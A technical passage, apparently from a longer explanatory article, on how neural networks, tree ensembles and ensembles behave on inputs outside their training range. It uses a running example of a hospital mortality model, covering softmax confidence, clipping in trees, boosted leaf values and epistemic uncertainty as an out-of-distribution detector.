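A network that reverts to its average prediction on an unfamiliar input of ordinary size can become nearly certain on a much larger one, even when the features fit the weights poorly. In the example above, an unfamiliar patient with features (0.3, 3) has log odds of −1.4 and a probability of 0.198. If the features grow tenfold, the log odds rise to 4 and the probability to 0.982. If they grow a hundredfold, the log odds reach 58, while the bias stays at −2. A network reverts only when the signal is small compared with the biases, and the signal eventually outgrows them as the features are scaled up in almost any direction.

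The theory of Kang and colleagues does not cover very large inputs because it assumes that no input vector is longer than 1. The ReLU networks in their main theorem have no biases, so doubling the input doubles the output, and the output is bounded only if the input is. Images are bounded because pixel values have a fixed range.

Layer normalisation limits the signal inside the network. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so (10, 20, 30) and (1000, 2000, 3000) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that one such layer anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully trained network keeps its expected output bounded. With no such layer, some training sets make the output grow without limit. They also trained finite networks on nine features of proteins with a surface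 area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested them on larger proteins. Networks with and without layer normalisation did about equally well on proteins in the training size range, but on the larger ones R² was 0.50 with it and 0.31 without it.

A network with bounded outputs can still be confident, because the gap between the logits may settle at a large value. Batch normalisation, another common kind, does not provide this bound. After training it uses fixed means and variances, so it is an affine function and the logits can still diverge. Kang and colleagues found similar trends on images with batch normalisation, layer normalisation and neither, so reversion on images does not depend on normalisation.

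The number of input features probably matters too. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that with very many features, an idealised ReLU network gives almost the same output for all inputs of moderate size, most of which are unfamiliar. The training inputs are also nearly perpendicular to one another, so the conditions under which their theorem guarantees divergence rarely hold.

Rocha and colleagues limited their claim of divergence because they accept reversion as a counterexample. They correctly point out that softmax probabilities cannot diverge. The logits still can, so a softmax alone offers no protection.

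They also argue that reversion can be the more dangerous failure, because a plausible constant arouses less suspicion than an obviously extreme prediction. This is convincing for a model that predicts the length of a hospital stay, because a doctor would question a prediction of 4,000 days but not one of five. It is less convincing for a classifier. A predicted death risk of 0.9999 is not obviously absurd, and reversion at least produces low confidence if the classes are balanced.

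### Why softmax confidence can detect unfamiliar images

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, set out to explain why confidence reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.99 on image benchmarks although nothing in the softmax is designed to measure familiarity. Leaving out the bias, they write the logit of class k as

zₖ = ‖wₖ‖ ‖h‖ cos θₖ

where h is the list of last-layer features, wₖ the weights of class k, and θₖ the angle between them. Confidence can fall because the features are weak, so that ‖h‖ is small, or because they occur in an unusual combination that matches no class well. Weak features have the same effect as a high temperature in temperature scaling.

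An unusual combination of features reliably lowers confidence only if the class weights point in evenly spread directions. Pearce and colleagues found that the class weights of trained networks are fairly close to evenly spread. When they fixed the class weights of a small digit classifier in unevenly spread directions, the classifier still labeled about 99.5% of digits correctly but became much worse at detecting pictures of clothing as unfamiliar.

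In another test, they gave a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 × 9 pixels. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence all contained traces of digits. They conclude that deep networks filter out whatever does not help distinguish the training classes. They consider plots of networks with two input features misleading, because these networks have few features to extract and the most obvious way to create an outlier is to magnify a training example.

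Pearce and colleagues then trained a network on each of five image collections and tested it against the other four. Entropy had an average AUROC of 0.884. A density model, which measures how common a set of last-layer features is in the training data, had 0.926. They attribute the difference of 0.042 to confident extrapolation and ambiguous familiar images, and the remaining 0.074 below a perfect score of 1 to unfamiliar images whose features coincide with those of familiar ones. If the density model was accurate, confident extrapolation caused at most a little over a third of entropy's errors.

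More recent tests on larger images are less encouraging. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 14 ImageNet classifiers. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, confidence and similar scores also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. On pictures of striped textures, these scores did about as well as guessing. They also rejected some familiar photographs with several objects, because the classifier was rightly unsure which object to name. The AUROC for telling such photographs from unfamiliar ones was only about 0.6.

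Results also depend on how unfamiliar the images are. In *OODD* (2025), the energy score, which is computed from the logits, had an AUROC of 0.895 on ImageNet's far-OOD collections and 0.759 on the near-OOD ones. *COSTARR* (2025) cites a "familiarity hypothesis" that fits this pattern. Under this hypothesis, scores based on logits reject inputs that lack familiar features but not inputs that have unexpected ones, so a dog with antlers might still be classified as a dog with high confidence.

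Most of these benchmarks use varied photographs for training. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that detectors that do well on such benchmarks perform worse when all the training images come from a single domain, such as medical imaging or industrial inspection.

### What to expect from an MLP on tabular data

None of the eight datasets Kang and colleagues used is tabular, so we can only infer from the mechanism how an MLP will behave on tabular data. Divergence is most likely when a ReLU network has few numerical features, no layer normalisation and no limit on the size of its inputs. Standardising a feature, as the hospital's software did with the temperatures, does not limit its size. Haas and Hüllermeier created their unfamiliar rows by taking values from a dataset about songs and scaling them with the means and variances of the original training columns. The scaled values can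 be very far from zero, which may help explain why the AU of their MLPs had AUROCs near 0.0.

Even without extreme values, a small network may continue a trend instead of falling back to an average prediction. In *Extrapolation and explainability in hadron mass predictions with machine learning* (2026), an MLP learned from conventional particles how much each heavy quark adds to a particle's mass. It extended this trend to particles with a second heavy quark, whereas a network that predicted the average mass would have missed the increase. The MLP had the lowest extrapolation error of four models.

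Preprocessing can rule out divergence before the data reach the network. Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart (2024), in *Better by Default*, introduce RealMLP, an MLP for tables that subtracts each feature's median, divides by its interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) and then applies

f(x) = x / √(1 + (x/3)²)

The result always lies between −3 and 3. If the median is 37 °C and the interquartile range is 1 °C, a temperature of 41 °C becomes 2.4 and the erroneous 370 °C becomes 2.9999. The network then treats the record much like that of a patient with an extreme fever. Its confidence can't keep rising as the error grows, but it won't necessarily fall either.

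Reversion is most plausible in a deep network with hundreds or thousands of features, when a record's individual values are ordinary but the weights barely respond to the pattern they form. It may also occur in large pre-trained networks for tables, such as TabPFN and TabICL, which take a whole training table as input and make predictions without further training. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) bases a warning system on the premise that these models are confident on familiar batches of data and uncertain on strongly shifted ones. An indirect measurement, based on how the training gradients interfere with each other, fitted the paper's explanation on nine of ten datasets.

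A hospital could check its mortality model by taking an ordinary record, raising one value step by step and plotting the predicted risk. The curve may approach 0 or 1, level off, or move toward the death rate in the training data, and its shape may differ between features.

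## What a tree ensemble predicts beyond its training data

The same curve for the hospital's gradient-boosted trees would look like a staircase. Each step begins where the temperature crosses a threshold in one of the trees. After the last threshold, the predicted risk stays the same, whether the temperature is 42 °C, 370 °C or higher. That prediction may be confident or uncertain, depending on what the trees learned from the patients at the edge of the data.

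### Why the staircase ends

A decision tree's training algorithm chooses each threshold by comparing how well many candidates separate the training examples that have reached that point in the tree. A threshold above the highest training value or below the lowest would send all of these examples to the same side, so the chosen thresholds lie between observed values.

Suppose that temperatures in the training data run from 33 °C to 41.8 °C, and that the trees split on temperature at 35.5, 38.2 and 39.4. A record with a temperature of 370 reaches the same leaf in each tree as a copy with a temperature of 41.8, because both temperatures are above all three thresholds and the records' other values are equal. Likewise, a temperature of 3.7 leads to the same leaf as 33, because both are below all three thresholds.

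Clipping a value means replacing it with the nearest value in the training range if it lies outside that range. For each feature,

clip(x) = min(max(x, lowest), highest)

and for any tree that tests single features and stores a constant in each leaf,

prediction(x) = prediction(clip(x))

If several features are out of range, each is clipped to its own range. The same rule holds for ensembles, because all the trees take their thresholds from the same training data. Every tree returns the same value for x and clip(x), so the sums and averages of the trees match. Everything else computed from the trees' values is also the same, including the probabilities, confidence, entropy, TU, AU and EU. These scores therefore don't change when a feature increases from its highest training value to a value a million times larger.

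Recalibration does not help either. Isotonic regression and sigmoid scaling are two common methods for adjusting a model's probabilities to better match observed frequencies. In *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels*, Dey, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested both on random forests and neural networks with 45 tabular datasets, and found that they failed completely outside the training data. Clipping explains the failure in forests. The forest returns the same probability for 370 °C as for 41.8 °C, so a correction that uses only this probability must give both records the same result.

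The curve usually flattens before the edge of the data. In the example, the highest threshold is 39.4, so the model treats a temperature of 370 the same as an ordinary fever of 39.5. If no tree tests temperature, the error does not affect the prediction.

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà multiplied features by up to 10,000 but did not test trees. Because trees effectively clip values at the outermost threshold, once a multiplier had pushed a value past that threshold, a larger one would not have changed an ensemble's prediction. An ensemble also has a finite number of leaves, so it can make only a finite number of different predictions. Its confidence can never exceed the highest confidence among them, whereas a ReLU network's confidence usually approaches 1 as inputs move farther from the training data.

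Missing values can complicate the rule. Some boosting software can split patients with a recorded temperature from those without one, and may place the threshold for this split outside the training range. The prediction then becomes constant only beyond that threshold.

### Exceptions and near-exceptions

Some trees fit a linear model in each leaf instead of storing a constant. A far input still reaches one outermost leaf, but the output there continues with a fixed slope, as it does in the last polytope of a ReLU network. If the output is a logit, confidence approaches 1. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) mentions linear leaves as an extension for its tree-based forecasting models, since trees with constant leaves cannot forecast values beyond the training range. Linear leaves bring their own errors. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020), which proposes a tree ensemble that can handle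 extrapolation, cites a 2007 paper by Loh and colleagues on these errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) describes a choice between flat extrapolation with constant leaves and overly confident extrapolation with linear ones, and proposes leaves whose uncertainty grows with distance.

Oblique trees compare a weighted sum of several features with a threshold. As one feature grows, it eventually outweighs the others in every sum that includes it, so the input stays in one leaf and the prediction becomes constant. But this may happen only far outside the training range, and that leaf may not be the one reached at the feature's highest training value. Clipping the feature to its training range can therefore change the prediction.

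Choosing thresholds at random does not change how a tree ensemble behaves outside its training range. *The scatter in the galaxy-halo connection* (2022) used Extra-Trees, a relative of the random forest that draws a random threshold for each candidate feature and keeps the best of these splits. It draws each threshold between the feature's lowest and highest values among the training examples at that point in the tree, so the thresholds still lie within the training range.

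Calculations before and after the trees do matter. The rule applies to the columns that the trees receive, including any calculated from other columns. If a table contains both a patient's weight and their body mass index, a tenfold error in the weight pushes both values out of range, and the trees in effect clip each one separately. Hyper-Trees use the trees' outputs as the parameters of a forecasting model, and *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* points out that the forecasts can leave the training range even if the parameters cannot. For example, if a tree returns a constant growth rate of 2 units a month, a forecast that multiplies this rate by time will rise indefinitely.

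### What the leaves of a forest store

If six of the ten training patients in a forest's leaf died, the leaf returns a risk of 0.6. How mixed the leaves are depends mainly on how far the trees grow, because each split is chosen to make the resulting groups less mixed. *The scatter in the galaxy-halo connection* notes that a tree of unlimited depth can memorise its whole training set. Each leaf of a classification tree grown this far contains only one outcome, except where patients with identical records had different outcomes.

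Such a forest has no mixed leaves, so each tree returns a probability of 0 or 1 for any input. The entropy of each tree's prediction is therefore 0, and AU is 0 for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. As a detection score, AU has an AUROC of 0.5, because every familiar input ties with every unfamiliar one. The forest can still be uncertain, but only if its trees disagree.

With a single feature, we can calculate how much the trees disagree. Suppose a forest uses only temperature and grows every tree until its leaves are pure. The forest draws each tree's resample with replacement, so a given patient appears in about 63% of the resamples. At 370 °C, a tree returns the outcome of the hottest patient in its resample. If the hottest patient in the hospital's data died and the next ten survived, about 63% of the trees predict death, and the predicted risk is 0.63. If the three hottest patients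 all died, at least one of them appears in about 95% of the resamples, and the predicted risk is at least 0.95. The outcomes of a few patients therefore determine the prediction for every temperature outside the range of the data.

A minimum leaf size makes the forest less dependent on individual patients. If each leaf must hold at least 20 patients, the outermost leaf of each tree averages at least 20 outcomes and is pure only if they are all the same.

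### What the leaves of boosted trees store

In gradient boosting, a leaf stores a correction to the running score. As Malinin and colleagues describe the standard procedure, each new tree approximates −g for every training example, where g is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the example's current score. The best constant for a leaf, in the sense of least squares, is the average of −g over its examples. XGBoost, a popular boosting library, also uses the curvature h of the loss. It chooses the leaf value w that minimises

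Σ(gᵢw + ½hᵢw²) + ½λw²

Here the sum runs over the training examples in the leaf, and λ is a penalty on large values. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = −Σgᵢ / (Σhᵢ + λ)

With two classes, an example with label y (1 for death, 0 for survival) and current probability p has g = p − y and h = p(1 − p). Before the first tree, let p be 0.5 for everyone. Each patient who died then has g = −0.5, each survivor has g = 0.5, and everyone has h = 0.25. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 1, a leaf with six deaths and four survivors gets

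w = 1 / (2.5 + 1) = 0.286

which raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.571. A leaf with ten deaths gets

w = 5 / (2.5 + 1) = 1.429

and a probability of 0.807. A forest would have returned 0.6 and 1.

Later trees continue from there. The table shows what happens if each of them puts the same ten patients together in one leaf again.

| Trees so far | Six of ten died | All ten died |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
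| 1 | 0.571 | 0.807 |
| 2 | 0.591 | 0.899 |
| 3 | 0.597 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.987 |

In the mixed group, the probability soon settles at the share of patients who died. The gradients of the deaths and survivals then cancel, so the corrections are close to zero. In the pure group, every gradient has the same sign, so the score keeps rising until training stops, though the corrections shrink as the probability approaches 1.

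One cannot tell from a single leaf's value whether its labels are mixed. The tenth correction for the pure group is only 0.13, less than half the first correction for the mixed group, because the earlier trees have already corrected most of the error. A leaf with mixed labels can also make a large correction if the earlier trees were badly wrong about its patients. Later trees may separate the six deaths from the four survivors by testing another feature, such as age, and the totals for the two groups then move apart.

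For boosting, the claim about mixed leaves must be about totals over all the trees. With two classes, the model is uncertain about a far input if the values of the leaves it reaches add up to a score near zero. This can happen when patients near the edge of the training data had different outcomes and the trees found no feature that separates them.

### The case for mixed leaves and the case against

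Haas and Hüllermeier illustrate their claim with a two-dimensional example with two classes, where the boosted trees do stay uncertain away from the data. One example cannot establish that this is typical. The model would have looked confident there if the outermost points on each side had all belonged to one class.

Dey and colleagues conclude the opposite, that forests and ReLU networks both tend to be overconfident outside their training data. They treat both as models that divide the input space into polytopes and apply one affine function in each. In a tree, the polytopes are the leaves and each function is constant. The polytopes at the boundary of the training data extend outwards without limit, so they cover the whole region outside it.

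They measure overconfidence against a definite standard. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class y for an input x is

P(y | x) = f(x | y) P(y) / Σₖ f(x | k) P(k)

where f(x | y) is how common inputs like x are within class y, and P(y) is the share of that class overall. Far from the data there is no evidence that x is more common in one class than in another. If all the f(x | k) are equal, they cancel, and P(y | x) = P(y). On this view the right prediction for the corrupted record is the overall death rate, which was 12% in the earlier example. Like the optimal constant solution of Kang and colleagues, it ignores the input.

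The argument about unbounded polytopes is correct, but for trees it proves only that the prediction is constant within each outer region. A ReLU network grows more confident farther from the data because its output has a slope there. A tree's output has no slope, so the tree is overconfident in an outer region only if the leaf at the edge was already more confident than the overall class proportions justify. Dey and colleagues therefore assume that the edge leaves are confident, just as Haas and Hüllermeier assume that they contain a mix of classes.

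Experiments by Dey and colleagues on 45 datasets provide some evidence. They scaled each dataset so that its longest training vector had length 1, and drew test points from spheres with radii from 1 to 5. At each point they compared the forest's confidence with the share of the most common class. A modified forest, whose predictions return to the class shares with distance, came much closer to this standard than the ordinary forest. But they measured the absolute difference, which counts too little confidence as an error as well as too much. The result therefore shows that forests miss the standard, but not that they are always too confident.

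Malinin and colleagues trained an ensemble of boosted models on three classes arranged in spirals and mapped its total uncertainty over an area extending beyond the training data. Outside the data they found sectors of high uncertainty. They explain that an input beyond the training range gets the same prediction as the closest training examples, so the models' behaviour at the boundary continues outwards. Uncertainty between two spiral arms that reach the boundary close together therefore extends outwards as a sector, while the prediction stays confident beyond parts of the boundary occupied by a single class.

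The trees give an input the same prediction as its clipped version, which may not be close to any training example if several features are out of range.

### What decides whether the edge is mixed

The labels at the edge of the training range matter most. Suppose a single tree divides the patients by one laboratory value into five leaves of equal size, from the lowest values to the highest. The table gives the share of patients who died in each leaf for two laboratory values. It also gives the AUROC of entropy as a detection score when all unfamiliar records lie below the training range and when all lie above it.

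| Laboratory value | Share who died, lowest leaf to highest | AUROC below the range | AUROC above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

With value A, the risk rises steadily, and the outcome is most predictable at the two ends. A record with an impossibly high value gets a risk of 0.9 and an entropy of 0.325. Familiar records have the same entropy in the two outer leaves and higher entropy in the three middle ones, so the entropy score ranks unfamiliar records level with or below familiar ones, when it should rank them above. With value B, the classes overlap at the high end. The score works well for a record above the range, which gets a risk of 0.5, a more uncertain prediction than four-fifths of familiar patients get. But it fails for a record below the range, where everyone survived, so the same model can detect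 a misplaced decimal point that makes a value too high and miss one that makes it too low.

Cases like value A are probably common, because trees choose the features that separate the classes best, and the classes often separate best at extreme values. This may explain some of Haas and Hüllermeier's results. On seven of their 23 datasets, the AU of boosted trees had an AUROC below 0.5, so the trees were typically more certain about unfamiliar rows than about familiar ones. The lowest figures included 0.08 for ESL, a dataset of job applicants, and 0.12 for LEV, a dataset of lecturer evaluations. In both, experts or students scored several qualities and also gave an overall rating, which should rise with each score. Such low figures would be hard to explain if fallback leaves were usually mixed.

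Leaf size also matters. Deep trees with small leaves can isolate a few extreme patients with the same outcome, while large leaves also include patients from farther inside the range, where outcomes are usually more varied. Haas and Hüllermeier left most LightGBM settings at their defaults, which require at least 20 training examples in a leaf. Eight of their datasets have fewer than 250 examples, so each leaf there must hold about a tenth of the training data or more, which makes leaves with mixed outcomes more likely. The AUROC of AU was above 0.5 on seven of these eight datasets, compared with nine of the other 15. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few datasets it could be due to chance.

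In boosting, regularization has a similar effect without mixing any labels. With λ = 1, the first tree gives a pure leaf with 100 patients a probability of 0.872, one with ten patients 0.807, and one with a single patient only 0.599. Leaves at the edge often contain few patients, so the penalty affects them more than most. Raising λ to 10 lowers the probability for the ten-patient leaf to 0.599. A small learning rate and few trees also keep the total score low. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 1, the first tree moves the ten-patient leaf only to 0.536. More trees can make up for a small learning rate, however, because the score of a pure group keeps growing as long as training continues.

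A mixed leaf can still give high confidence. Suppose 12 of the 100 patients in the outermost leaf died, so that its predicted risk of 0.12 equals the overall death rate. This is the right prediction by the standard of Dey and colleagues, but its confidence is 0.88, the predicted probability of survival, as it would be for a network that reverts to its average prediction. Confidence on inputs far from the training data is low only if the classes in the edge leaf are close to balanced.

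### Corners without data

If only the temperature is wrong, clipping produces a record that may well resemble a real patient with a high fever. If several values are wrong, clipping moves the record to a corner of the training range, where several features are extreme at once and there may be no patients. For example, the data may include very tall people and very light people, but no one who is both.

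Every leaf in a tree contained training examples when it was created. But an input reaches one leaf in each tree, and no training example may reach that same combination of leaves. Dey and colleagues call the regions where this happens polytopes that the training data do not populate. The prediction there combines corrections that the trees learned from different groups of patients.

These corrections may cancel. Suppose ten patients had high values of two blood markers and died, and ten had low values of both and survived. Either marker separates the two groups perfectly. The first boosted tree splits on marker A and the second on marker B, with the same settings as before. For a patient with two high values, the corrections are 1.429 and 0.755, which give a probability of death of 0.899. For a patient with a high A and a low B, they are 1.429 and −0.755, and the probability is 0.662. The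 model can therefore be less certain about a patient unlike those in its training data even when all its leaves are pure.

Whether this happens is largely a matter of chance. If both trees had split on marker A, they would have fitted the 20 patients equally well, but the record with a high A and a low B would have had a probability of 0.899. *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (2024) analyses a similar case, in which a feature x₂ is 0 for all training examples with x₁ ≤ 0 and 1 for all those with x₁ > 0. An input with x₂ = 0 and x₁ = 5 therefore never occurs in the data. A tree that splits on x₂ first sends this input to a branch where every training example has x₁ ≤ 0, and returns the prediction for x₁ = 0. A tree that splits only on x₁ returns the prediction for x₁ = 5. The paper is about Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features, and it warns that the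 share credited to x₂ may shrink or vanish depending on which of these equally accurate trees training produces.

The corrections can also add up to higher confidence than the model has on any of its training data. Suppose the log odds of death are −1 for most patients, either of two rare conditions raises them by 2, and no patient in the training data had both. Patients with neither condition have a risk of 0.269 and those with one have a risk of 0.731, so the model's confidence in the more likely outcome is 0.731 for every training patient. If separate trees test for the two conditions, a patient with both gets log odds of 3 and a risk of 0.953. Doctors might agree with this prediction, but the model has no examples to support it, and its confidence does not indicate that the combination is new.

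Tree ensembles can therefore extrapolate a pattern into a region without data, as long as each feature stays within its own range. For example, *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) trains a random forest on 1,000 points with two features, where no point has positive values for both. It then plots the prediction for each point as the first feature varies and the second stays fixed. In the empty quadrant, the predictions still rise with the first feature, as they do where there are data. Saying that trees do not extrapolate is misleading unless the claim is limited to values beyond the range of a single feature.

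Malinin and colleagues deliberately created a larger gap. They used two categorical features with nine values each and provided 1,000 training examples for each of the 81 combinations except those inside a heart-shaped hole. Every category appeared in the training data, but the boosted models could give arbitrary predictions inside the hole, and their total uncertainty there was also arbitrary. Only the disagreement between separately trained models clearly showed where the hole was.

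Corners also affect how to interpret the evidence on mixed leaves. The rows that Haas and Hüllermeier built from song data and randomly drawn categories probably had many features out of range at once, as did Dey and colleagues' test points at the larger radii. Both experiments therefore mostly tested combinations of extreme values. High AU in such an experiment may come from mixed leaves or equally from corrections that cancel, and the published scores do not distinguish between the two.

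A hospital can find out exactly what its boosted model will predict when an error pushes a single feature outside its training range. It takes an ordinary record, sets the feature to its lowest and then to its highest training value, and notes the two predictions. By the clipping rule, any out-of-range error in that feature of that record gives one of these two predictions. With 30 features, this takes 60 predictions per record. Checking for errors in all 30 features at once would require predictions at 2³⁰ corners of the training range, more than a billion, and nearly all of them would contain no patients.

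## What disagreement within an ensemble adds

Suppose the hospital trains ten ReLU networks on the same records, changing only the random seed, and gives all ten the record with a temperature of 370 °C. If each network returns a probability very close to 0 or 1, AU is almost zero. EU can still be large, because some networks may predict death and others survival.

### Ten members that are each certain

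When every member is certain of its prediction, epistemic uncertainty (EU) equals total uncertainty (TU), which is the entropy of the averaged prediction. That average is the share of members that chose each class, so with ten members and two classes EU can take only six values, one for each split from 10–0 to 5–5.

| Division of the ten members | EU |
|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 0.325 |
| 8–2 | 0.500 |
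| 7–3 | 0.611 |
| 6–4 | 0.673 |
| 5–5 | 0.693 |

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, prove that, in general, when AU is 0, EU depends only on how many members choose each class, regardless of which class gets which number. Counted this way, ten members can divide among three classes in 14 ways.

The sign of each member's slope determines which class it favours. In the earlier example, the gap between the logits grew by 0.02 per standard deviation, and the wrong temperature, 370 °C, entered the network as 333. If five members have a slope of 0.02 and five have a slope of −0.02, then for a patient whose risk is otherwise 0.5, they return 0.51 and 0.49 at 39 °C, and EU is a negligible 0.0002. At 370 °C they return 0.9987 and 0.0013, and EU rises to 0.683, which is close to its maximum.

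If all ten slopes are positive, all ten members instead approach the same answer as distance increases, and EU falls to 0. This is more likely for a feature with a clear effect on mortality, because every member learns the same trend from the data. A large error may therefore be easier to detect in a feature that hardly matters than in an important one.

We can roughly estimate the risk that an ensemble misses a record because all its members agree. Networks that differ only in their random seeds are independent draws from the same training procedure, so each has the same chance of predicting death for this record. If that chance is 0.9, all ten networks agree 35% of the time, and fifty would agree only 0.5% of the time. But if the chance is 0.99, even fifty agree about 60% of the time, so a larger ensemble helps little when the networks tend strongly towards the same prediction.

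EU is a better score than TU here because TU also counts noise in the labels. A far record that splits the ten members 9–1 has a TU of 0.325. A borderline patient to whom all ten members give a risk of 0.6 has a TU of 0.673, and so looks more unfamiliar. The far record has an EU of 0.325, while the borderline patient has an EU of 0.

### What the members can disagree about

A deep ensemble, like this one, consists of networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. A different sample of patients would also have produced different networks, and a deep ensemble does not capture this source of uncertainty. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, separated the epistemic uncertainty due to the seeds from that due to the data by training one ensemble on the full data and others on randomly reweighted versions of it. The seeds usually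 contributed more, which helps explain why deep ensembles work well although all their members see the same examples.

The theory behind this comparison assumes that the model family contains the true relationship between features and labels, which is doubtful far from the data. All ReLU networks continue their outermost linear piece, so if the true risk reverses direction there, every member of the ensemble can be wrong. Disagreement reflects only the assumptions on which the members differ, so it can miss errors that come from assumptions they share.

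### Scores that stop changing

Ulmer and Cinà proved that EU levels off as an error grows. Their Theorem 1 shows that when a single feature grows and the others stay fixed, confidence, TU, EU, and class variance each converge to a fixed value. Class variance is the variance of the members' probabilities, averaged over the classes. The theorem assumes that each member's matrix of slopes, V, has no zero entries in the last polytope that member reaches.

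The proof extends the argument for a single network. Each member eventually stays in one of its own polytopes, where the softmax saturates, so the gradient of the member's probabilities with respect to the input tends to 0. All four scores are functions of these probabilities, so by the chain rule their gradients also tend to 0. For example, once ten members have saturated in a 5–5 split, a larger error changes neither the split nor the EU of 0.693.

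The scores would converge along this line even without the condition on V, because the softmax of linearly changing logits always has a limit. The condition is meant to ensure that the scores also stop responding to the other features. As with a single network, it fails where a decision boundary runs parallel to the axis of the growing feature. Each ensemble member has its own boundaries, and Ulmer and Cinà found that the regions where the condition fails can expand or shrink, depending on how diverse the members are.

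They illustrated the theorem with 500 training points from the dataset of two crescents, known as "half-moons", and mapped EU for three kinds of ensemble:

- Monte Carlo dropout uses one network and switches off random units at each pass, so that repeated passes act as members. EU was low around the data, but also in a band that continued into empty space.
- A plain ensemble of separately trained networks reduced this band.
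- An anchored ensemble, which pulls each member's weights towards a different random starting point to keep the members diverse, removed it almost completely.

Ulmer and Cinà suggest that dropout produces variations on one solution, while separately trained networks often arrive at different ones. The evidence is a set of plots for one dataset with two features, so it illustrates what diversity can do without establishing how common the effect is.

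Ulmer and Cinà conclude from the theorem that these scores cannot reliably identify unfamiliar inputs. Convergence alone does not establish that, because the scores could converge to a high value. If the members split 5–5 on every far input, EU would be at its maximum for all of them and would separate them perfectly from familiar inputs with lower EU. The theorem does not determine the value EU converges to. Ulmer and Cinà observe that it seems to depend on how much the members disagree, but leave the relationship as an open question.

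*Calibrated and uncertain?* tested whether the uncertainty of binary classifiers rises where data are missing, and found that it was nearly always close to zero there. The two main datasets had two features, and their class proportions depended only on the distance from the centre. Training data became sparse beyond a distance of 20 or 30, and the unfamiliar test points lay at distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000. The paper measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the members' probabilities, which, like EU, is 0 when they all agree. Far from the data, where the ReLU classifiers reached a probability of about 1, the standard deviation was about 0 for both plain ensembles and dropout. The one exception was an ensemble trained on 5,000 points from one dataset, whose members diverged and gave very noisy results.

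This agreement probably comes from the design of the data, since every member was trained on the same trend in every direction. When the researchers gave both classes the same distribution, leaving no trend to extend, the ensemble's predictions far from the training data varied greatly with the direction and the training settings. They also searched for settings that would raise uncertainty far from the training data on the main datasets. Some did, but those networks performed worse on familiar data, often much worse. Replacing ReLU with tanh sometimes raised uncertainty without reducing accuracy, though not consistently across datasets.

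### Three ways to vary a boosted model

A boosted model has no random initial weights, so its members need another source of variation. Malinin and colleagues compared three.

Stochastic gradient boosting fits each new tree to a random subsample of the training data, half of it in these experiments. Training with ten different random seeds gives an ensemble of ten models. This method is simple, but it doesn't guarantee that the variation among the models matches the uncertainty that remains after training.

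Stochastic gradient Langevin boosting uses all the data and adds random noise to the gradients that each tree has to fit. It also shrinks the existing model slightly at every step:

Fₜ(x) = (1 − γε) Fₜ₋₁(x) + ε hₜ(x)

The small constant γ is the only addition to the ordinary boosting formula. The noise keeps the model moving among solutions that fit the data about equally well, and the shrinkage keeps the scores from drifting away. With suitable values for both, the distribution of the models approaches the Bayesian posterior, which weights each possible model by its prior plausibility and its fit to the data. Convergence is guaranteed only in the limit of many steps.

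Both methods take ten times as much computation as a single model. A virtual ensemble avoids this by treating shortened versions of one model as its members. From a Langevin model with 1,000 trees, Malinin and colleagues took the versions with 550, 600 and so on up to 1,000 trees. Adding up the trees for the full model already produces all the partial sums, so the ten predictions take no more computation than one. But the members overlap heavily. Even the longest shares 55% of its trees with the shortest, which limits how much their predictions can differ.

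### The heart and the spiral

Disagreement works well for detecting the heart-shaped hole in Malinin and colleagues' training data. The target was a number, so they measured EU as the variance of the members' predicted means. Ten Langevin models disagreed throughout the hole and hardly at all outside it, and the map of EU showed no trace of the border itself. The virtual ensemble also detected the hole perfectly, but its EU values were much smaller.

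The two blood markers from the previous section show how this can happen. Patients with high values of both died and patients with low values of both survived, so either marker alone separates the two groups. Suppose five boosted models split only on marker A and five only on marker B, with two trees each. All ten give a patient with two high values a risk of 0.899, so EU is 0. For a patient with a high A and a low B, the models using A give 0.899 and those using B give 0.101, so EU is about 0.37. Both kinds of model fit the training data equally well, but they disagree on this combination, which the training data doesn't contain.

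The three-class spiral, which had continuous features, was harder. EU distinguished the regions outside the data from the borders between classes, but traces of the borders remained visible. Malinin and colleagues attribute these traces to "jitter", meaning that each model places its thresholds at slightly different values, so the models disagree about inputs between those thresholds. If five models switch from a risk of 0.1 to 0.9 at 38.2 °C and five at 38.4 °C, a patient at 38.3 °C has an EU of 0.368 despite being ordinary. The virtual ensemble had difficulty distinguishing such borders from unfamiliar regions.

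In both tests EU was much smaller than AU, so it contributed little to TU. Its small size doesn't affect the AUROC of a detector that uses EU alone, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. On real tabular data, too, Malinin and colleagues found EU to be a far better detector than TU.

### Why clipping limits disagreement

Clipping a temperature of 370 °C to the highest training temperature leaves every boosted member's prediction unchanged, so the members disagree exactly as much about the original record as about the clipped one. The training data includes patients at that upper limit, and their outcomes constrain all the members.

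For two classes, a formula that Jain and Bates discuss gives an idea of how much disagreement remains. When the members' predictions differ only slightly,

EU ≈ variance of the predictions / (2p(1 − p))

where p is their average. Take a leaf with n patients, a share p of whom died, and let each member recompute that share from a random resample. The variance is p(1 − p)/n, so EU is about 1/(2n). A leaf with 20 patients has an EU of about 0.025, and one with 200 about 0.0025. If the leaf is pure, resampling changes nothing and EU is 0.

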